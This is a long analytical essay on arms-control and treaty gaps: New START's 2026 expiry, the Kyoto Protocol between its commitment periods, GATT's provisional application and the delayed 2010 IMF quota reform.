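The claim that the two governments had nevertheless reached an understanding comes mainly from unnamed officials. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported on the day the treaty expired that the two governments were close to a deal. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had discussed the treaty with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about the war in Ukraine. One source said both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new one. An American official said the deal would have to be a "handshake" because the law did not permit an extension. But two sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the plan, and another confirmed only that the talks had taken place.

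The public statements were much less definite. Leavitt said she was not aware of any such deal. Trump wrote on social media that day that, rather than extend a badly negotiated treaty that was "being grossly violated", American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". A Reuters story in Arab News, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026), presented this as his answer to Putin. But Trump ruled out only extending the treaty, which was no longer possible, and did not mention observing its limits voluntarily.

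On 6 February the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an understanding in Abu Dhabi that both sides would "take responsible positions" and that talks should begin as soon as possible. When reporters asked about the six months, however, he said that an informal extension was hard to imagine in this field and that any extension would have to be formal. This was odd, since Putin had offered an informal arrangement in September. Perhaps Moscow wanted a public American commitment rather than a private one. The US military announced only one result on these matters from the Abu Dhabi talks, which was that high-level military dialogue, stopped in 2021, would resume.

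Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia's moratorium would remain in effect "only as long as the United States does not exceed" the limits, as quoted in CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. He added that he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to abandon them. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, denied that there was a "gentlemen's agreement" with Moscow. According to RFE/RL's *New START*, he said that the United States was no longer bound by the limits and that decisions about its forces were up to the president and the Pentagon. He also said that the matter was "still in the President's hands", as quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (2026).

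Yeaw's denial is the clearest official statement on the American side, but it doesn't settle what Witkoff and Kushner discussed, because Axios had reported that the State Department's arms control officials took no active part in the Abu Dhabi talks. Whatever the envoys said there, the United States made no public promise to match Russia's, although it had made one for the SALT limits in 1977.

### Arguments over a one-year bridge

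Most supporters of Putin's offer made modest claims for it. Sokov called it largely symbolic, because the weapons programmes already under way would not noticeably change the strategic balance for several years, but he saw no disadvantage in accepting. He also thought a joint announcement would ease criticism from non-nuclear states at the April 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to CISAC's analysis, a year of restraint would keep relations more predictable and give the governments time to learn whether a new agreement was possible, and the United States could still put more warheads on its missiles if it was not. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told a Senate committee two days before the expiry that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads.

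Opponents objected that the United States would be accepting limits it could not properly check. CISAC conceded that American confidence in Russia's compliance with the warhead limit would decline over time. But turning down the offer did not bring the inspectors back. Sokov thought that Russia would almost certainly have rejected a request to restore verification, and that restoring it would probably have required approval and money from Congress. Governments could improve verification without inspectors. FAS describes a proposal by one of its analysts and Igor Morić of Princeton University for countries to cooperate in monitoring each other's launchers and bombers by satellite. Satellite monitoring would help more with checking the limits of 700 and 800 than with counting the warheads on each missile.

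Another objection was that Russia had broken arms control treaties. It had violated New START by refusing inspections, and it had earlier developed and tested a cruise missile prohibited by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which led to that treaty's end in 2019. It had complied better with New START's numerical limits, and the State Department suspected at most a small, temporary excess of warheads. Putin was offering to keep those limits but not to restore inspections and data sharing, where most of the violations had occurred.

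The objection about China would have applied even if Russia had complied perfectly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was on pace to pass 1,000 by 2030. Yeaw divided the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals into six blocks, with strategic and shorter-range weapons counted separately for each country, and complained that New START had limited only two. In 2023, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress had recommended that the United States plan to reload some or all of its reserve warheads so that it could fight Russia and China at the same time. People who accept this reasoning consider the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads too low for the United States.

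China refused to join. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and urged the United States to accept Russia's offer. China clearly had an interest in limits that bound only those two countries. Still, a one-year pledge would not have stopped the United States from preparing for a larger Chinese arsenal, and most of the extra warheads the United States might want would have taken many months to deploy.

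It is less clear which party the lapse favoured. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Michigan Public (2026) that the war in Ukraine had left Russia short of money and not particularly interested in building up its arsenal, though it valued being America's equal. A government in that position would want to keep the limits. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian state media report, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on Washington's readiness to use its spare nuclear capacity. His account is partisan, but it fits the idea that a party which expects to do better without limits will be slow to negotiate. Gottemoeller's warning suggests that American confidence in winning an arms race might be misplaced.

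### No negotiations by December 2026

The talks that Peskov said should begin as soon as possible had not begun ten months later. In June, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said Moscow had noticed signals from Washington about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. But there was no dialogue, and resuming one would require a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In late September, Peskov said negotiations should have started "yesterday" because they would need lengthy work by experts, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

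Part of the difficulty is that Russia no longer agrees to treat nuclear weapons separately from the rest of its relationship with the United States, as the two countries mostly did during the Cold War. Two days before the expiry, Ryabkov said the United States would first have to make far-reaching changes in its approach to Russia as a whole. Trump suggested in 2025 that arms control talks might have to wait until the war in Ukraine ended. China has also linked nuclear talks to other disputes. It suspended its talks with the United States in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

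Trump, Putin and Xi issued a four-point joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the last point, they repeated the old principle that no country can win a nuclear war and none should ever fight one, and they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration contains no limits, no date for the dialogue and no commitment to observe New START's numbers. Putin told reporters that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

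The next day Ryabkov said the meeting might become a starting point, but there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). He added that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new types of arms were appearing (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

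In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, a December 2026 editorial, the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, called the Shenzhen declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". It noted that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in 2022 and had held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. It recommended that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. Such a freeze would again be informal adherence, but to current force levels and with China included.

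### Warheads and launchers since February

Neither government is known to have gone above the old limits since February 2026. Neither has to declare its numbers any more, though, and the fastest way to exceed 1,550 is to put stored warheads on existing missiles, which analysts call uploading. FAS estimated in February how far each side could go:

| Forces | Possible increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
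| US land-based missiles | up to 400 warheads | years for the part that needs more missiles in silos |
| US submarine missiles | 400 to 500 warheads | many months |
| US bombers | up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles | days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 warheads | no estimate |
| Russian submarine missiles | 200 to 300 warheads | no estimate |
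| Russian bombers | hundreds of weapons | relatively quick |

These are estimates of what the two countries could do, and FAS thought a maximum upload highly unlikely. American submarine missiles have room for 800 to 900 more warheads, but filling every missile would leave commanders without the option of a smaller strike, and each submarine would have to return to port for loading. New START counted each bomber as a single warhead regardless of how many weapons it could carry, so arming the bombers fully would change the real balance considerably without much affecting the total under the treaty's rules.

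The clearest sign of American preparation came in July 2025, when Congress provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes on the US Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines after 1 March 2026. The Navy had disabled four of the 24 tubes on each submarine to comply with New START, so converting them back could eventually add 56 launchers. In October 2026, however, Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted 20 operational tubes on each submarine. Howard, a US Navy officer who wants a larger fleet, also points out that the twelve Columbia-class submarines planned as replacements will have only 16 tubes each. With or without a treaty, the total would fall from 280 working tubes now to 192.

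Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in February that the United States had non-deployed warhead capacity it could use "if directed by the president", but he did not announce a decision to use it. Russia has made its restraint conditional on American restraint, but it has continued to test weapons that New START did not cover, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo.

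Ten months is too short to judge whether the lapse will lead to a larger build-up. A government that decided in February to load more warheads on its submarines might not have finished by December, and outsiders would have trouble seeing the result. They would also see no change if both governments had quietly chosen restraint, or if they only lacked money and shipyard capacity. A build-up next year would not necessarily be due to the lapse, since American planners were already considering one in 2023 because of China.

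The expiry in 2026 did not lead the two governments to negotiate. When START I expired in 2009, they were already negotiating and wanted their inspections back, and they soon signed a successor. By 2026 they had gone six years without inspections, so the expiry took away little that either side was still receiving, and each had demands that the other could not easily meet. The year that Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027, when Russia is due to decide whether to keep observing the limits.

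## The Kyoto Protocol between its two commitment periods

Unlike New START, the Kyoto Protocol had a successor text ready when its quotas expired on 31 December 2012. On 8 December, at a conference in Doha, its parties had adopted an amendment setting quotas for 2013 to 2020. No quotas were in force for the next eight years, but most of the countries concerned kept their emissions below the amendment's limits.

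### Emission quotas with an end date

The industrialised countries with quotas included Russia and other former communist states. Annex B of the Protocol gave each country a percentage, and the quota was a total for the whole period:

quota = percentage × emissions in the base year (usually 1990) × number of years

If a state had emitted 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990 and its limit was 92 percent of that level, it could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the five years from 2008 to 2012. It received one allowance for each of those tonnes, and after the period it had to hand in an allowance for every tonne it had emitted. States could trade allowances and use credits from projects that reduced emissions elsewhere, mostly in developing countries under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A state that exceeded its quota would lose 1.3 tonnes of its next quota for every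 tonne over, so the penalty worked only if there was a next quota.

Article 3 set quotas only for 2008 to 2012, although the Protocol itself had no end date. It also required the parties to start considering the next quotas at least seven years before the first ones ended, which they did in 2005. These talks did not extend the old quotas. New quotas required an amendment, which would enter into force ninety days after three quarters of all parties had accepted it and would bind only the parties that accepted it. Most parties were developing countries, so most of the acceptances had to come from states that would have no quota themselves.

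By 2010 the parties could see that they might not have second-period quotas in place when the first period ended in 2012. They asked the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty to which Kyoto belongs, what a gap would mean in law. According to the UNFCCC's *Legal considerations relating to a possible gap* (2010), industrialised countries would have no international limit on their emissions after 2012. The 1992 treaty would still require them to compile national emissions inventories. It was doubtful whether they would have to maintain the stricter measurement systems that Kyoto had added, or supply the extra data used to check compliance with a quota. The committee that judged compliance would remain, but it could not deduct a penalty from a second-period quota until the second period began. There were legal arguments both for and against the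 CDM's authority to continue issuing credits.

The quotas therefore lapsed by default, but part of the verification continued. The opposite happened in New START's last three years, when the limits were still in force but inspections had stopped.

### The secretariat's three options

The secretariat examined three ways to avoid a gap, and each had a legal obstacle. One was to change the amendment procedure. Some treaties use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every party that does not object within a set time. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can adjust its limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. Kyoto's parties had received similar proposals, including one for a four-fifths vote. But changing the procedure itself required an amendment that three quarters of the parties would have to accept, so the change would probably come too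 late for 2013. It would also bind only the parties that accepted it, which could leave Kyoto with two amendment procedures.

The parties could also apply the new quotas provisionally under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention. States had used provisional application before to bridge gaps between successive treaties, particularly in agreements on commodities such as timber. But some constitutions don't let a government take on treaty duties before parliament has approved them. The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement on energy trade and investment, addressed this by requiring signatories to apply it provisionally only as far as their constitutions and laws permitted. The UNFCCC secretariat warned that such clauses create uncertainty about what each state has agreed to do. It also stressed that no state could be made to apply an amendment provisionally without its consent.

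The last option was a rollover, which would have extended the first period, for example to the end of 2014, with the old percentages. It might have suited states whose laws already contained the old figures, but it also required an amendment, with the same wait for acceptances unless the parties applied the extension provisionally. The conference could have extended the period by an ordinary decision instead, but in the secretariat's view this would have been only a political commitment. An extension could also have postponed the final accounting for the first period and any resulting penalty.

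All three obstacles arose because the drafters of 1997 gave the quotas an end date without saying what would apply if the next quotas were late. By 2010 the parties could no longer add a binding rule in time.

### The decision at Doha

Developing countries wanted the new quotas to bind from 1 January 2013, before the amendment entered into force. Several of their delegates warned that the quotas would otherwise be voluntary (Chee, 2012, *Kyoto Protocol second commitment period still mired in differences*). The African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) drafted a clause to prevent this. Their *Africa-AOSIS proposal on provisional application* (2012) required every party to apply the amendment provisionally unless it notified the UN before 1 January that its constitution, laws or domestic procedures did not allow it. A negotiating draft from UNFCCC (2012) included both this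 version and one that let each party choose whether to apply the amendment provisionally.

Australia opposed provisional application on behalf of the Umbrella Group, which in Doha also included Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Norway, Russia and Ukraine. It said that some parties, which it did not name, could not implement provisional application, and that doing so would not make the second period any more real. Chee reported that the European Union told the same meeting it would apply the second period immediately, regardless of when ratification came. Developed countries had also raised constitutional objections a year earlier. In *Who's Afraid of Provisional Application?* (2011), published in the campaigners' newsletter ECO, environmental groups replied that Australia, Iceland and Norway were applying the Energy Charter Treaty provisionally at the time. This suggests that constitutional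 law was an obstacle for fewer governments than the objections implied, though applying a treaty on energy trade differs from accepting a national limit on emissions.

The parties settled on the weaker version. The decision in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013) recognises that parties "may provisionally apply" the amendment and requires them to notify the UN if they do. Parties that do not do so "will implement their commitments" from 1 January 2013 in line with their national legislation or domestic processes. The decision also reaffirms that the second period began on that date, regardless of when the amendment entered into force.

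The second route gave a government nearly everything that provisional application would have, without the legal duty. Unsurprisingly, no state seems to have chosen provisional application. The United Nations' *Amendement de Doha au Protocole de Kyoto*, the official list of acceptances and declarations, records no notice of it. In a letter to governments, *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2013), the UNFCCC had reminded them of the option and offered help with the procedure.

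From 2013, adherence to the Doha Amendment was therefore informal, though domestic law backed it in some places. In September 2020, when Britain extended its acceptance to Gibraltar and other territories, it told the United Nations that it and those territories would continue to comply "on a voluntary basis" until the amendment entered into force. Delegates from developing countries had predicted that compliance would be voluntary.

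### Who took a quota and who accepted the amendment

Thirty-seven states and the EU took a second quota. This table gives the main ones, together with the countries that had quotas in the first period and declined another:

| Party | Second quota (% of base-year emissions) | Acceptance of the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU and its member states | 80 | EU in December 2017, Poland last in September 2018 |
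| Norway | 84 | June 2014 |
| Switzerland | 84.2 | August 2015 |
| Australia | 99.5 | November 2016 |
| Ukraine | 76 | never |
| Belarus | 88 | never |
| Kazakhstan | 95 | never |
| New Zealand | none | November 2015 |
| Japan | none | never |
| Russia | none | never |
| Canada | none, left the Protocol in December 2012 | – |

Japan and Russia had announced in December 2010 that they would not take a second quota. They argued that limits made little sense while the two largest emitters, China and the United States, had none. China was a developing country under the Protocol, and the United States had never ratified it. New Zealand remained a party but made its pledge for 2020 under the 1992 treaty, where the pledge was not legally binding.

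Canada gave the year's notice that the withdrawal clause required, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but in 2011 they were nearly a fifth above it. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. By leaving, Canada avoided both that cost and the deduction from a later quota. When the penalty for missing a target falls in the next period, a state that expects to miss its target has a reason to leave before that period starts.

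These departures left a small regime. The EU and five other countries that had said they would join produced about 13 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2011, according to a ministerial answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2012).

Acceptances of the Doha Amendment came in slowly. By November 2013 three of the 144 required had arrived, from Barbados, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates. IISD (2014) reported eleven by the following August. The number reached 109 in early 2018, and Nigeria supplied the last one needed on 2 October 2020. The amendment entered into force ninety days later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the second period. The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, entered into force in less than eleven months. Its threshold was lower (55 parties with 55 per cent of global emissions), and governments wanted it in force quickly.

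The theory that deadlocks last when the default suits a party with a veto only partly explains this delay. States with quotas could tolerate the default because it constrained them less than the amendment would. The EU took five years to accept, and Italy declared in 2016 that its obligations would take effect only once the EU and every member state had accepted, which meant waiting for Poland. But some of the states that most wanted a binding second period were just as slow. Bolivia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia belonged to a group that demanded provisional application at Doha, yet according to the United Nations list, Bolivia and Egypt accepted the amendment in 2020 and Saudi Arabia never did. A high acceptance threshold can cause a long delay even when nobody intends one, because states without quotas, like these three, have little to gain at home from a parliamentary vote on other states' quotas.

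The length of the second period made the delay matter more. Small island states had wanted it to last five years, so that the weak quotas on offer would expire sooner. The EU preferred eight, as did the Umbrella Group, which pointed out that its members had built their domestic policies around 2020. If the period had ended in 2017 and acceptances had come in at the same rate, it would have ended almost three years before its quotas took effect.

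The amendment allowed a state to strengthen a weak quota by proposing a lower percentage for itself. The change would take effect the following January unless more than three quarters of the parties voting objected, a much easier process than a normal amendment. However, UNFCCC's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* shows that this rule was part of the amendment, so it too entered into force on the last day of the period.

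### Emissions from 2013 to 2020

The EU produced most of the emissions that the second quotas covered. Its emissions were about 18 per cent below the 1990 level in 2012, and the quota required them to average 20 per cent below that level over the next eight years. Emissions were about a quarter below the 1990 level by 2019 and roughly a third below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The EU finished the period with a large part of its quota unused.

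EU law explains the EU's conduct better than the Protocol does. In 2009, more than three years before Doha, the EU had legislated for a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2020. One law set a shrinking cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry. For every tonne they emitted, they had to surrender an allowance or pay a fine of €100. Another law gave each member state annual limits on emissions from transport, buildings, farming and other sectors, and the European Commission could take a government that broke them to the EU's Court of Justice. At Doha the EU explained that it could apply the second period at once because its law already provided for it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 November* (2012). The EU's domestic law determined its quota, since the EU offered at Doha what it had already decided to do.

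EU policy did not change noticeably when the EU accepted the amendment in 2017 or when the amendment entered into force in 2020, which suggests that the treaty's legal status did not matter much. The Protocol still deserves some credit for that policy, because the EU had created its emissions market in the early 2000s largely to meet its first Kyoto quota. By 2013 the first commitment period had left the EU with laws, regulators and companies used to paying for emissions, none of which depended on a second period.

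Other countries show how far domestic rules could substitute for the treaty:

- **Norway** emitted about as much as in 1990 for most of the period, well above its quota of 84 per cent. It took part in the EU's emissions market, and its government also bought tens of millions of credits from projects abroad to cover the difference. EU law did not require those purchases. Norway had announced its targets at home with broad support in parliament, and credits had become very cheap.
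- **Switzerland** had a law requiring a 20 per cent cut by 2020, and narrowly missed that target with a cut of 19 per cent, despite the pandemic. The Kyoto quota was an easier test, because it required an average cut of 15.8 per cent and allowed foreign credits.
- **Australia** repealed its carbon price in July 2014, with no Kyoto quota in force to restrain it. It nevertheless ended the period with more than 400 million tonnes to spare, including units left over from the first period. Its quota was loose because its 1990 baseline included the clearing of forests, which had since declined.

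Emissions in countries without a quota make it even harder to credit the Protocol with reductions. Japan's emissions fell faster than the EU's between 2013 and 2019, but from a peak after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when Japan was burning more coal and gas to replace nuclear power. Canada's emissions stayed roughly level until the pandemic. Fuel prices, recessions and reactor closures probably affected national emissions more than whether a country had a binding quota or only a political promise.

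The Protocol probably did restrain states through its accounting. Each quota was an eight-year total, which the parties had agreed to count from 2013, so a government that let its emissions rise during the gap would have to make up for the increase if the amendment entered into force. Iceland exceeded its share of a joint quota with the EU and had to make up for it, buying more than three million surplus allowances from Slovakia in 2023. Expert teams had meanwhile reviewed the reports in which governments calculated their quotas, as UNFCCC's *Action taken on reporting and review of information submitted by Parties* records, so the figures were ready.

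Counting backwards in this way suits greenhouse gases because their effect on the climate depends on the accumulated total, so a cut in 2018 can offset most of the harm from an excess in 2014. Retroactive counting would work much less well for a ceiling on AI training runs, because a developer that has trained a prohibited system still has it when the ceiling comes back into force.

### What happened to credit prices

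The price of CDM credits collapsed before the quotas expired, mostly for reasons other than the gap. A credit for one tonne cost more than €20 in the summer of 2008 and less than €1 by the end of 2012. CDC Climat Research's *International negotiations* (2012) found no prospect of recovery in the medium term.

Europe's recession helped lower the price of Kyoto credits. European companies were the main buyers, and when they produced less they needed fewer permits of any kind. The price of the EU's own allowances, whose validity did not depend on a second Kyoto period, fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to about €7 at the end of 2012. Credits fell further because their supply kept growing while EU law limited companies to using about 1.6 billion of them from 2008 to 2020. Companies had used more than a billion by the end of 2012. From 2013 the EU also refused credits from newly registered projects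 unless the projects were in the poorest countries.

Demand for credits also fell because Canada, Japan and New Zealand no longer needed them to meet a Kyoto quota. The Doha decision allowed only states with a second quota to trade credits for the second period. The negotiators meant this partly as a penalty for opting out, but with credits priced under €1, losing access to the market was a small penalty. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, New Zealand warned at Doha that the restriction would probably leave too little demand for CDM projects.

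The gap itself explains fairly little of the shortage of buyers, which came mainly from the failure to agree on a broader treaty with tighter quotas. Uncertainty about the second period must have discouraged some investors before 2012. But ratifying the narrower amendment on time would not have brought back Japan and Canada or raised the EU's limit, and EU companies could keep using credits under EU law whether or not it was in force.

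The low prices hurt the Adaptation Fund as well as project developers. The fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, received 2 per cent of the credits from CDM projects and got most of its income from selling them. The UNFCCC secretariat had warned in 2010 that a gap between commitment periods could reduce this income by reducing the number of credits. Instead, the fall in price reduced it, and by the Doha conference the fund's chair considered the fund's existence at risk.

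### The surplus from the first period

Negotiators at Doha also had to decide what to do with billions of unused allowances. The surplus came from the quotas set in 1997 rather than from the gap. Those quotas were based on 1990 emissions, and the economies of Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had shrunk drastically since that year. Ukraine's quota for 2008 to 2012 allowed it to emit as much each year as it had in 1990, although it was emitting less than half that amount. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Australia told the conference that the surplus could be as high as seven billion tonnes, more than the EU emitted in a year.

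The Protocol let states carry unused allowances into the next period. If all these allowances had remained freely tradable, states with second quotas could have bought them instead of cutting emissions. The parties kept the carry-over but restricted its use. Each state with a second quota would put its old allowances in a reserve account, and could draw on them only if its emissions exceeded its new quota. It could buy other states' old allowances only up to 2 per cent of its own first-period quota. Australia, the EU, Japan, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Switzerland then declared that they would not buy any. Russia, which held the largest surplus, could not sell it because it had no second quota and so could not have a reserve account.

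The amendment also prevented a new surplus by cancelling any part of a state's second quota that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. For example, a state might have emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 42 million a year in 2008 to 2010, roughly Ukraine's situation on a smaller scale. A quota set at 76% of its 1990 emissions would give it 608 million tonnes for eight years. Eight times its recent emissions is 336 million, so it would lose the other 272 million. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, thought the rule could set an important precedent for future targets, according to its briefing *Doha decisions on the Kyoto surplus explained* (2013).

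In a footnote to the amendment, Ukraine called the surplus "legitimately acquired sovereign property" and rejected any cancellation or limit on its use. At the closing session, Russia protested that it had asked to speak before the conference president gavelled the whole package through, and that he had not put a counter-proposal from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus to the meeting. Kazakhstan, which had not had a quota in the first period, asked how the rule applied to it, and the secretariat replied that the text was ambiguous (UNFCCC (2013)). Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never accepted the amendment. It bound only the countries that accepted it, so by refusing they lost only second-period allowances that they would have had trouble selling.

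A rollover would have made this problem worse. Under the old percentages, the state in the example would have received 100 million allowances for every year of deadlock and used 42 million. Its surplus would have grown by 58 million a year, giving it good reason to prolong the talks. The lapse removed that incentive and gave the other parties an opportunity to correct the quotas before granting new ones. Because a rollover preserves mistakes in the original division, there is an argument for basing it on recent actual use, or on a shrinking quota, when the old figures are far too generous.

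### Why provisional application lasted for GATT

The best-known example of provisional application is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which remained provisional for 47 years. Twenty-three governments negotiated it in 1947, and the first eight, including the United States and Britain, began applying it on 1 January 1948 under a Protocol of Provisional Application. They expected an International Trade Organization to absorb it soon afterwards, but the US Congress never approved that organisation, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950. The World Trade Organization replaced GATT in 1995. By then more than 120 governments belonged to GATT and had used it to negotiate eight rounds of trade agreements and settle many disputes.

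Domestic law was much less of an obstacle for GATT than it later was for Kyoto. Congress had already authorised the president to cut tariffs by agreement with other countries, so he could apply the new tariffs without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Governments also promised to follow many of the other rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. For example, GATT required governments to show that subsidised imports had harmed a domestic industry before imposing duties on them, but the United States could keep imposing duties without showing this because its statute was older than the agreement. The African and island states' proposal at Doha would also have excused governments, but by letting them opt out altogether.

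GATT members also had a reason to stay. Any member could leave on sixty days' notice, but its exporters would lose their right to low tariffs abroad. If a member raised a tariff above the agreed level, the countries it hurt could withdraw concessions of equal value. A country that drops its emission quota, by contrast, still benefits from everyone else's cuts. The tariff limits also had no end date. A member could renegotiate a limit, but the old one normally stayed in place until it did, so GATT combined provisional application with a rollover.

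Such arrangements are common, though few last so long. The UN Secretariat's *Provisional application of treaties* (2017) examined more than 40 multilateral treaties with such arrangements from the previous two decades, and a significant number were commodity agreements. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft guidelines and draft annex constituting the Guide to Provisional Application* (2021) cautions that provisional application is not a substitute for entry into force or a way around domestic procedures. It can also end easily. Russia had applied the Energy Charter Treaty provisionally for about fifteen years when it gave notice in 2009 that it did not intend to become a party, and provisional application ended about two months later.

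## IMF quotas while the 2010 reforms waited for the US Congress

The rollover at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has operated for decades, unlike the one in the Washington Naval Treaty, which was never used. The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and each member has a quota with no end date. In December 2010 the members approved a new division of the quotas that gave more to China and other growing economies. The new division needed the approval of the US Congress, and the old quotas applied until it took effect in January 2016.

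### What an IMF quota sets

Each IMF member has a quota, a sum in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account, whose value follows a basket of major currencies. According to the IMF's (2026) guiding principles on quota reform, the quota determines how much a member must pay in and most of its voting power. It also guides how much the member can borrow and fixes its share of any new SDRs the Fund creates for all members. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota.

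The Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires the Board of Governors to conduct a general review of quotas at least every five years. A review may end without any change, and if it runs late, the quotas stay as they are. Changing them requires 85 per cent of the total votes. Even then, a member keeps its old quota until it has consented to the new one and paid the difference. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) notes that two members had still not consented to the 2010 increases, so they still had the quotas that nearly all other members had replaced a decade earlier.

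### From approval in 2010 to effect in 2016

The 2010 reforms were to double total quotas from about SDR 238.5 billion ($329 billion) to SDR 477 billion ($659 billion). More than 6 per cent of the shares would move to emerging and developing economies and other under-represented members, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016). These are the shares of some large members, with their shares of the world economy at market exchange rates, from the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms*:

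| Member | Old quota share (%) | New quota share (%) | Share of world GDP, 2013 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.69 | 17.40 | 22.4 |
| Japan | 6.56 | 6.46 | 6.6 |
| Germany | 6.12 | 5.58 | 4.9 |
| France | 4.51 | 4.23 | 3.8 |
| United Kingdom | 4.51 | 4.23 | 3.4 |
| China | 4.00 | 6.39 | 12.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93 | 2.10 | 1.0 |
| India | 2.44 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Brazil | 1.79 | 2.32 | 3.0 |

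China had the strongest grievance. Its quota was smaller than France's or Britain's, though its economy was more than three times the size of either. India's old share roughly matched its economy at market exchange rates but fell short after adjusting for India's lower prices, and members disagreed about which measure to use. The Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for changes at the IMF and World Bank, reports in *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* that European countries together held over 30 per cent of the shares but accounted for less than 20 per cent of the world economy.

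The Governors hoped to have the reforms in effect by their annual meeting in October 2012. Their two main conditions for the quota increases were that members with at least 70 per cent of quotas consent and that an amendment to the Articles enter into force. Under the amendment, members would elect all 24 directors on the Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day, and the five largest members would no longer each appoint one. The amendment needed acceptance by three fifths of the members, which was 113 countries, with 85 per cent of the votes. The United States had about 16.75 per cent, so the amendment could not enter into force without its acceptance.

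Most members accepted the amendment fairly quickly. By January 2014, 141 members with 76.1 per cent of the voting power had done so (IMF 2014), and a year later 146 members with 77.1 per cent had. By March 2015, 163 members with 80.17 per cent of quotas had consented to their quota increases, which comfortably met the condition on consents and left only the amendment outstanding. The amendment would hardly have affected the United States, which has enough votes to elect a director by itself, but because the two reforms were linked, Congress was holding up both.

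Under US law, the administration cannot agree to change the US quota or amend the Articles unless Congress authorises it. The Obama administration first formally requested authorisation in its fiscal 2014 budget, published in April 2013, when the reforms were already six months late. In the spring of 2014 the Senate added the reforms to a bill on aid to Ukraine, but Congress removed them before passing it. Congress also left them out of the spending bill at the end of that year. It approved them in the spending act that Obama signed on 18 December 2015. The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, and members could then pay for their new quotas.

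### Why Congress could afford to wait

The reforms would have changed little for the United States. Its quota share would have fallen by 0.29 percentage points, leaving it with its veto, and its total financial commitment to the Fund would have stayed the same. During the delay, the country kept the largest vote, its own director and a say over every loan. The consequences for it were mostly diplomatic. Other governments complained at the Fund's meetings, and the administration, which had promoted parts of the reform, had to explain why it could not deliver them.

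The old arrangement also gave the United States more control over its money. It had promised about $65 billion through its quota and about $106 billion through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing credit line from 38 members. The Executive Board can approve a loan from quota money by a simple majority, but the Fund can use the NAB only after lenders with 85 per cent of its commitments agree, so the United States could block its use. The reforms would have moved much of the American money from the NAB to the quota. Opponents in Congress thought taxpayers' money should stay under the stricter procedure, and some doubted that emerging economies would support the Fund's existing policies.

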